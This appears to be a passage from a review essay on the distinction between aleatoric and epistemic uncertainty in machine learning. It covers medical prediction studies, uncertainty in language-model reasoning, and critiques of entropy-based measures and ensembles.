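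*Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes attempts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to automate the review of reports about harmful drug reactions. Its explanation of aleatoric uncertainty closely resembles the survey's opening. Both use a coin toss and refer to a stochastic component of the process that generates the data. Ball and colleagues cite the survey in the same paragraph, along with the 2014 paper by Senge and colleagues, which they describe in more detail because it deals with medical decisions.

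The same paragraph contains the phrase "irreducible epistemic uncertainty", which contradicts the survey's definition. Ball and colleagues use it for the uncertainty that remains when a human expert assesses a report, and they assume that experts have the minimum amount. The phrase makes some sense if the expert will only ever see the report. If a report does not say when the patient took the drug, expertise cannot supply the date, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for anyone who has only the report. It is epistemic if the expert can phone the patient's doctor.

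### Do medical researchers measure epistemic uncertainty?

Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) write in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* that estimating epistemic uncertainty for deep learning remains largely unexplored in medicine, and that there is no consensus on the best method. Some medical studies measure only aleatoric or total uncertainty, and others estimate epistemic uncertainty for a whole population instead of for each patient. Most work concerns images, and little uses patients' records to predict the course of a disease.

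Blattmann and colleagues are unusual in adopting the survey's narrower terms, dividing epistemic uncertainty into model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty. They define approximation uncertainty as the survey does, as ignorance about which of the many functions that fit the data is the true one. They repeat Hüllermeier and Waegeman's argument that model uncertainty is negligible for sufficiently flexible networks, but not their complaint that most methods neglect the possibility of a misspecified model.

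Their experiment used records of 7,664 men with prostate cancer, 536 of whom died of it within 13 years of diagnosis. They compared three ways of predicting these deaths:

- an ensemble of 500 separately trained networks
- a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights
- a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a network designed to become less certain as a new patient differs more from those in the training data

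All three methods predicted deaths about equally well, and their probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. Blattmann and colleagues also ranked the patients by epistemic uncertainty. With SNGP, predictions were worse for patients with higher uncertainty, as one would hope, but with the other two methods, predictions were better for those patients.

To find out why, Blattmann and colleagues built an artificial data set in which the amount of data varied along one axis and the mixture of classes along the other. SNGP's estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose where data were scarce. The estimates from the other two methods depended mostly on how mixed the classes were, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

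They suspect the cause is how networks learn. They measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), across the possible models. When p is close to 0 or 1, even a large change in the log-odds barely affects the training loss, so the models' log-odds can vary widely. Under a common approximation, the variance is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01. The measured uncertainty can therefore be about 25 times as high for a patient who is almost sure to survive as for one with an even chance, even when there is just as much relevant data on both.

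The artificial test favours SNGP somewhat, because it equates epistemic uncertainty with a lack of nearby data, which SNGP is designed to detect. The prostate results are stronger evidence because they compare uncertainty with actual errors, but they come from one trial and one disease. De Jong and colleagues, however, conclude from other experiments that current methods cannot adequately separate the two kinds of uncertainty in classification, so doctors cannot yet safely base different actions on them.

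Blattmann and colleagues propose showing doctors a score for epistemic uncertainty beside each prediction. If the score is high, the researchers recommend that doctors rely on their own expertise or seek more data. If it is low but the patient's risk is close to the average, the researchers say further review adds little. This advice is sound for rereading the same records, but the allergy study shows why it should not discourage a doctor from ordering a new test.

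### Why language models fit the distinction poorly

The survey's theory starts with a fixed input and a known list of possible outcomes, such as "sensitised" and "not sensitised". A language model instead writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same answer can take many forms. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia is equally likely to write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". The entropy over these three responses is 1.58 bits, although the model always gives the same answer. Counting the three as one outcome reduces the entropy to 0.

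A chatbot can also gain new features in every exchange, whereas a medical classifier's designers choose its features before training. If someone asks how much paracetamol to give, the right answer depends on whether the patient is an adult or a small child. No amount of training data would reveal which, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for the question as asked. But the model can ask for the patient's age and weight, and the uncertainty disappears once the user replies. In the survey's terms, the reply adds a feature and so changes the setting.

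Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, show how the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift when researchers apply it to prompts. They looked at more than 50 large biomedical models, including language models and models that combine text with images, and found that almost a third came with no robustness tests. Two of the tests they propose are based on the distinction. The test for aleatoric uncertainty would paraphrase or reformat a prompt to see whether the answer changes. The test for epistemic uncertainty would withhold essential context, for example by showing the model a chest X-ray and asking about a knee injury.

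Both tests would be useful, but under the survey's definitions their labels could almost be swapped. Paraphrasing a question does not change its correct answer, so a model that changes its answer has a flaw that better training could remove. In contrast, a chest X-ray contains almost no information about a knee, so even a perfect model could not diagnose a knee injury from it. More training would help the model recognise this problem, but only different information about the patient would make a diagnosis possible. Xian and colleagues propose these tests but report no results from them.

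### Tracking uncertainty through a chain of reasoning

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction experimentally in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers measured uncertainty at every token of these steps and examined whether the way it changes predicts a correct final answer.

The researchers could not use the full entropy decomposition because its epistemic part is impractical to calculate for models of this size. Instead, they estimated epistemic uncertainty from how sensitive a token's probability is to small changes in the model's parameters. They split aleatoric uncertainty into two measures. "Committal" uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, and "distributional" uncertainty is the entropy over all possible tokens.

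The two aleatoric measures can diverge. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.9, committal uncertainty is 0.09 regardless of how the model distributes the remaining 0.1. But entropy is 0.47 bits if all of the remainder goes to one other token, and 1.47 bits if it is spread evenly over a thousand others.

Grünefeld and colleagues calculated all three measures for the next token and for the eventual answer, then summarised each of the six resulting curves with five numbers, such as its slope and its average over the early part. A simple statistical classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was correct. The researchers tested five fairly small models, of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and logic puzzles.

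They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the mathematics problems, it scored between 0.727 and 0.807. For one model, it scored 0.783, compared with 0.702 for an earlier method based on the model's internal computations. Using only the first 300 tokens, it scored up to 0.801. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct attempts than in incorrect ones. Scores on the logic puzzles varied much more, from 0.799 for the largest model to 0.519 for the smallest.

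These results show that the measures carry useful information, but not that they separate the survey's two kinds of uncertainty. A school mathematics problem has one correct answer, and chance plays no part in it. The best possible predictor would be certain of the answer, so by the survey's definitions all of a model's uncertainty is epistemic. Grünefeld and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as variability that no further training could remove, but they measure how widely one particular model spreads its probabilities, and a better model would often spread them less. Hüllermeier's random-looking list of remainders raises the same difficulty.

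Some of the measured uncertainty concerns only wording, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore". Measures of uncertainty about the final answer should avoid this problem, but they predicted correctness slightly less well than measures of uncertainty about the next token. Epistemic uncertainty alone was slightly less predictive than either aleatoric measure.

In their 2025 position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Michael Kirchhof, Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too limited for systems that converse with a user. They propose new research questions instead of adapting the existing measures. They want researchers to study the uncertainty that arises when a user leaves out facts or does not fully specify a task, and to develop agents that reduce it through follow-up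 questions. They also want agents to express uncertainty in words as well as numbers.

Their proposal keeps one of the survey's main reasons for distinguishing types of uncertainty, which was to help a system decide when to ask for more data. But the missing information often concerns the user's situation, as in the paracetamol example, rather than the patterns a model learns in training. Expressing uncertainty in words will also need testing. De Jong and colleagues describe a system for heart recordings that uses phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "consider", but nobody yet knows how these affect doctors' interpretations.

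### Does the survey help researchers choose a method?

The medical papers mostly use the survey to define terms, and they choose their methods for other reasons. Popat and Ive picked three methods that they considered fundamental and that other researchers often use for comparison. Shayakhmetova and colleagues chose a Bayesian network because its probability tables are easy to inspect and it can reason in both directions, for example from asthma back to sensitisation. Werthen-Brabants and colleagues suggest randomly switching off parts of a neural network and observing how its predictions vary, and they cite the 2016 paper that introduced this technique. Ball and colleagues do not choose a measure of uncertainty, because they think the FDA first needs a clearer account of how its reviewers decide whether a drug caused a reaction.

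Blattmann and colleagues come closest to using the survey to choose a method. They cite its argument about flexible models as a reason to use deep networks instead of simpler methods such as linear regression or decision trees. But the survey did not settle which kind of network to use, and two papers that cite it for their definitions disagree on this. De Jong and colleagues recommend ensembles for estimating epistemic uncertainty, and suggest the variance of the log-odds as a cleaner measure of it. Blattmann and colleagues tried this combination on the prostate cancer data, and it gave higher uncertainty scores to the patients whose outcomes it predicted better.

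## Does criticism of the distinction tell against the survey?

Most of the recent critics of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty object to earlier papers or to common practice, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman have written some of the criticism themselves. A few objections apply to the survey, mainly those to its claim that flexible models have almost no model uncertainty and to its use of ensembles to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

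### Two words for many quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for. "Epistemic uncertainty", for instance, has meant how sparse the training data are near an input, how much the candidate models' predictions vary, and how much a new observation would reveal about the model. They cite the survey for the basic idea that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's state of information, but direct their detailed criticism at a 2016 work by Gal and a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal.

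In those works they find four meanings of aleatoric uncertainty: randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the candidate models' predictions, and the entropy that would remain after training on infinite data. These can differ. For example, if the true relationship is a curve and the model can only fit straight lines, even infinite data will leave its predictions more uncertain than the noise alone would make them.

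They add that the entropy decomposition only estimates how much uncertainty infinite data would remove, and that the estimate can be poor when data are few. If a learner considers every bias of a coin equally likely, the formula gives an epistemic part of 0.279 bits, which is an average over all those biases. But endless tossing would remove none of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin is fair, and all of it if the coin has two heads.

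The epistemic part can still be useful for choosing which data to label. In experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues reproduce, it worked better for this than total entropy, although it was a worse estimate of the uncertainty that infinite data would remove. They suggest that it tracks how much the next few labels would reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more when a system acquires only a few labels at a time.

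Their alternative starts from a decision and defines uncertainty as the loss someone expects from the action that is best given their beliefs. This expected loss is the variance when the task is to guess a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. Other decisions give other measures. Suppose the loss is 1 for treating a healthy patient and 10 for leaving a sick one untreated. A doctor who puts a patient's chance of disease at 0.5 should treat, with an expected loss of 0.5. The doctor should also treat a second patient whose chance is 0.1, but the expected loss is then 0.9. By this measure the second case is more uncertain, whereas entropy is higher for the first (1 bit against 0.469).

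The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which further data would lower the expected loss. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the way of collecting data. The survey does this in part, by defining the best predictor by a loss and making the distinction depend on the setting. But its list of what makes up a setting omits the loss and the way of collecting new data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues ask for more precision than the survey offers. Their criticism of the entropy decomposition also applies to the survey insofar as readers learned the formula there.

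Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci go further in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 essay for the ICLR conference, and say that popular definitions of the two terms directly contradict each other. Their position paper on language-model agents gives an example, adapted here to a coin. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two models, one that always predicts heads and one that always predicts tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum. But under axioms that other researchers proposed in 2023, it should fall as the learner rules out models, so with only two left it is close to zero. The entropy decomposition gives an epistemic uncertainty of 1 bit for these two models, and only 0.279 bits when every bias is still possible.

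Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe both version space learning and the entropy decomposition. In version space learning, a learner keeps every model that agrees with all the data so far, and uncertainty about the model corresponds to the size of the remaining set. In the entropy decomposition, this uncertainty increases with disagreement among the models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman do not claim to have reconciled such measures, and they end by asking for a derivation of them from basic principles.

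### When more data do not help

Reducibility is a separate problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data would remove, is inconsistent with the usual measure, mutual information. The proof uses a simple construction that amounts to two coins, a fair one and a trick one that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. A learner has to predict the trick coin but may toss only the fair one.

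The learner still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the trick coin however often it tosses the fair one. The entropy decomposition counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, because anyone who knew which trick coin it was would know the result. But by the usual definition none of it is epistemic, because more training data would not reduce it. A single toss of the trick coin would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove.

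The problem remains even when the training data include a few relevant cases. If on average one toss in a thousand uses the trick coin, the expected uncertainty is still 0.90 bits after 100 tosses and 0.37 bits after 1,000.

Young names the survey alongside Kendall and Gal as a source of the reducibility criterion, but acknowledges that Hüllermeier and Waegeman asked what "reducible" means before they adopted it. They have a good defence, because the information that removes epistemic uncertainty in the survey need not be more of the same data. It can be a Swahili dictionary, for example, and more data do not reduce model uncertainty. They also warn that a strong discrepancy between training and test data can make it difficult, if not impossible, to assess uncertainty. This warning applies to a learner who trains on one coin and has to predict another.

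Young anticipates this reply. If any information counts, the definition and the measure agree, but the definition no longer helps anyone decide which data to collect. Some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more data from the usual source, which in the two-coin case would waste their whole budget. This is a criticism of how engineers use the distinction more than of the survey, though the survey has no separate term for uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove.

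Another of Young's examples supports the survey's earlier claim that a change of setting can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. Someone has to predict a fair coin toss and cannot see the position of an unrelated switch. Knowing the position would not help, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Then a sensor reports that the toss and the switch match. Knowing the position would now reveal the result, so the whole bit of uncertainty has become epistemic.

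Hüllermeier has kept both the definition and the caveat. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (2025), written with Sale and Javanmardi, he still describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle by more data or a better model. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026), a workshop paper by Sale, Bülte and colleagues including Hüllermeier, emphasises that whether a source of uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the task and the modelling assumptions.

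### The statisticians' objection

In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), Gruber, Schenk and colleagues observe that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what counts as knowledge, since even a die roll would be predictable to someone who could measure the die's every movement. They therefore fix the features first, define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given those features, and call the rest epistemic. Up to this point, they agree with the survey.

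They disagree with the survey's claim that flexible methods such as neural networks have almost no model uncertainty. In their view, one can assume this only if the data contain every relevant feature, measured without error.

Their analysis shows how missing features can make uncertainty estimates wrong. Suppose two annotators each score half of a set of items. The two sets of scores have the same average, but one has a variance of 4 and the other a variance of 36. If the data do not record who scored which item, even a perfect model will estimate a variance of 20 for every item, so its prediction intervals will be too wide for one annotator and too narrow for the other. A more flexible network can't fix this. Even if the data included the annotator's identity, standard training might not use it, because it does not help to predict the score.

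The claim about flexible models holds under the survey's own definitions. The survey defines the best possible predictor relative to the recorded features, so a missing feature adds to aleatoric uncertainty and not to what the survey calls model uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also said that they were taking other assumptions for granted. But the wording could lead readers to the stronger conclusion that a flexible network leaves little doubt about whether the model is adequate. Blattmann and colleagues relied on the claim when they chose deep networks for prostate cancer records, which are unlikely to contain every relevant feature.

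Gruber and colleagues also fault the survey for not covering uncertainty that arises while researchers collect data or after they deploy a model. This criticism is slightly too strong, since the survey mentions drifting data and disappearing categories, though it says little about how to handle them.

Their doubt about whether the two kinds of uncertainty add up to a total is justified for some measures but not others. In a linear regression, noise with a standard deviation of 3 and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 4 give a total standard deviation of 5, not 7. The variances do add up (9 + 16 = 25).

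### Are entropy and mutual information the right measures?

Hüllermeier has questioned the entropy decomposition too. In 2023 he, Lisa Wimmer and three colleagues published a paper on whether conditional entropy and mutual information, the formula's measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, are appropriate. Young describes it as an axiomatic critique, meaning one that tests a measure against properties a good measure should have. In 2026 Hofman, Damke and colleagues published *probly*, a paper about a software library from Hüllermeier's group. They write that the formula violates several such properties but remains standard practice, especially in deep learning.

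The formula gives a coin of entirely unknown bias a lower epistemic score than a coin known to have either two heads or two tails, although many people would expect complete ignorance to receive the highest score.

Even someone who accepts the formula has to estimate its value, and Young's results suggest that ensembles, which the survey uses for this purpose, can estimate it poorly. In a noisy version of the two-coin problem, the trick coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. The correct epistemic part is 0.531 bits, however often the learner tosses the fair coin. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement was 0.33 bits after very little training and 0.0005 bits after the longest training. Each network had learned to give the best single prediction, a probability of one half, so the networks agreed even though the doubt about the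 trick coin had not decreased.

Young shows that when linear models instead fit one fixed data set perfectly, their disagreement depends on the spread of the random starting weights, which an engineer chooses. Practical ensembles fall between these two extremes. The survey's version came from work with decision trees, which Young did not test, so the objection applies most directly to people who use neural networks.

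An approach that needs less computation is to train one network to output its epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over possible probabilities. In their 2022 *Pitfalls* paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved, in Young's summary, that minimising a loss does not encourage faithful estimates of this uncertainty.

Suppose, for example, that two networks predict the tosses of a fair coin. The first assigns all its probability to the coin being fair, and the second treats every bias as equally likely. If training applies the logarithmic loss to each network's averaged prediction, both lose 1 bit per toss, so training favours neither. If training instead averages the loss over each network's distribution, the first still loses 1 bit but the second loses 1.44. Training then favours certainty that the coin is fair, even if the network has seen only a few tosses.

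Engineers can add a penalty that keeps the reported distribution wide, but the strength of the penalty then largely determines the reported uncertainty. In a position paper on estimating epistemic uncertainty, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) cite Bengs and colleagues for the conclusion that such estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. Scores could then show that the prediction for one patient is less certain than the prediction for another, but not by how much.

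### Testing estimates against human disagreement

The survey noted that researchers have no correct answer to check an uncertainty estimate against. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), which Hüllermeier co-wrote, uses images labelled by several people as a partial substitute.

If 30 of 50 people call a picture a cat and 20 call it a dog, the reference probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 has an expected logarithmic loss of 1.42 bits, while the best possible prediction has a loss of 0.97 bits. The difference of 0.45 bits is the model's regret, the part of its loss that a better model could avoid. Regret measures the whole gap between the best possible predictor and the trained model, so it combines what the survey calls model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty.

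Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs; eight DCIC data sets on subjects such as plankton and tree species; and APPA-REAL, a collection of faces with several guesses of each person's age. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic scores identified images with high regret, and compared this ranking with the rankings from three common tests. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

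| Test compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting images from a similar source | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Detecting images from a very different source | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Skipping uncertain images | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

For DCIC, a single figure covers the detection of foreign images. The low numbers have a theoretical explanation. The ideal way to detect a foreign image is to compare how common such images are in the two sources, which does not depend on how well the model predicts their labels. The best image to label is the one whose label would most improve predictions on all the others, and labelling a rare image with high regret may improve those predictions very little.

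On DCIC, even using the true regret to select cases for labelling worked about as well as random selection or worse. Standard scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction generally did better on both DCIC and APPA-REAL. These results matter for the survey because it gave active learning as one of its main reasons for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. However, Gruber and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which labelling the cases with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing by entropy or at random. How useful the distinction is for active learning seems to depend on the measure and the data.

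The high numbers in the last row are weak evidence that the methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty. On most of the data sets, images with a high total loss also had high regret, so a method could do well on both tests without separating the two. On two DCIC data sets where loss and regret clearly differed, Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-off between them. Combining a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates typically reduced this shortfall by only 4% on one data set and 9% on the other, compared with using the better estimate alone.

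Human labels are an imperfect reference because they show how people respond to a picture, and a cat that 40% of people take for a dog is still a cat. The experiments also used only one network design per data set, but they are still a more direct test than the survey could offer. Paplhám and colleagues mention a complementary approach by Jiménez and colleagues, who retrained models on many data sets generated by a known artificial process. The methods Jiménez and colleagues tested captured part of the variation between the trained models but none of their shared bias, which is consistent with the survey's criticism that most methods neglect model uncertainty.

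Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is meant to support. They note that Bickford Smith and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman now agree with their critics on this point.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Hüllermeier still defends the distinction. The Munich Center for Machine Learning's page *Research Group Eyke Hüllermeier* lists a position paper by Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier, *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*, for the NeurIPS conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026.

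A theorem by Paplhám and colleagues gives one reason to agree. They consider a system that may decline to answer and must limit both its total loss and its regret. The best rule is to decline when a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too high, with at least half the weight on the epistemic part. Suppose two cases each have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but the epistemic part is 0.1 bits in one and 0.8 in the other. A rule based on the total treats them alike. With three quarters of the weight on the epistemic part, the scores are 0.3 and 0.65, so the system would decline the second case first. The theorem assumes that the true values are available, and the experiments suggest that current estimates are too poor for the rule to help much.

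The critics' own proposals also keep much of the distinction. Young keeps aleatoric uncertainty and divides only the epistemic kind. Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the two terms, but their framework still has a reducible and an irreducible part. However, they give a reason to doubt that the division is necessary. Nobody has infinite data, so they recommend estimating how much a realistic amount would help. A hospital deciding whether to pay for fifty more labelled scans needs to know what those fifty would improve. It can decide without knowing how much uncertainty would remain after infinitely many.
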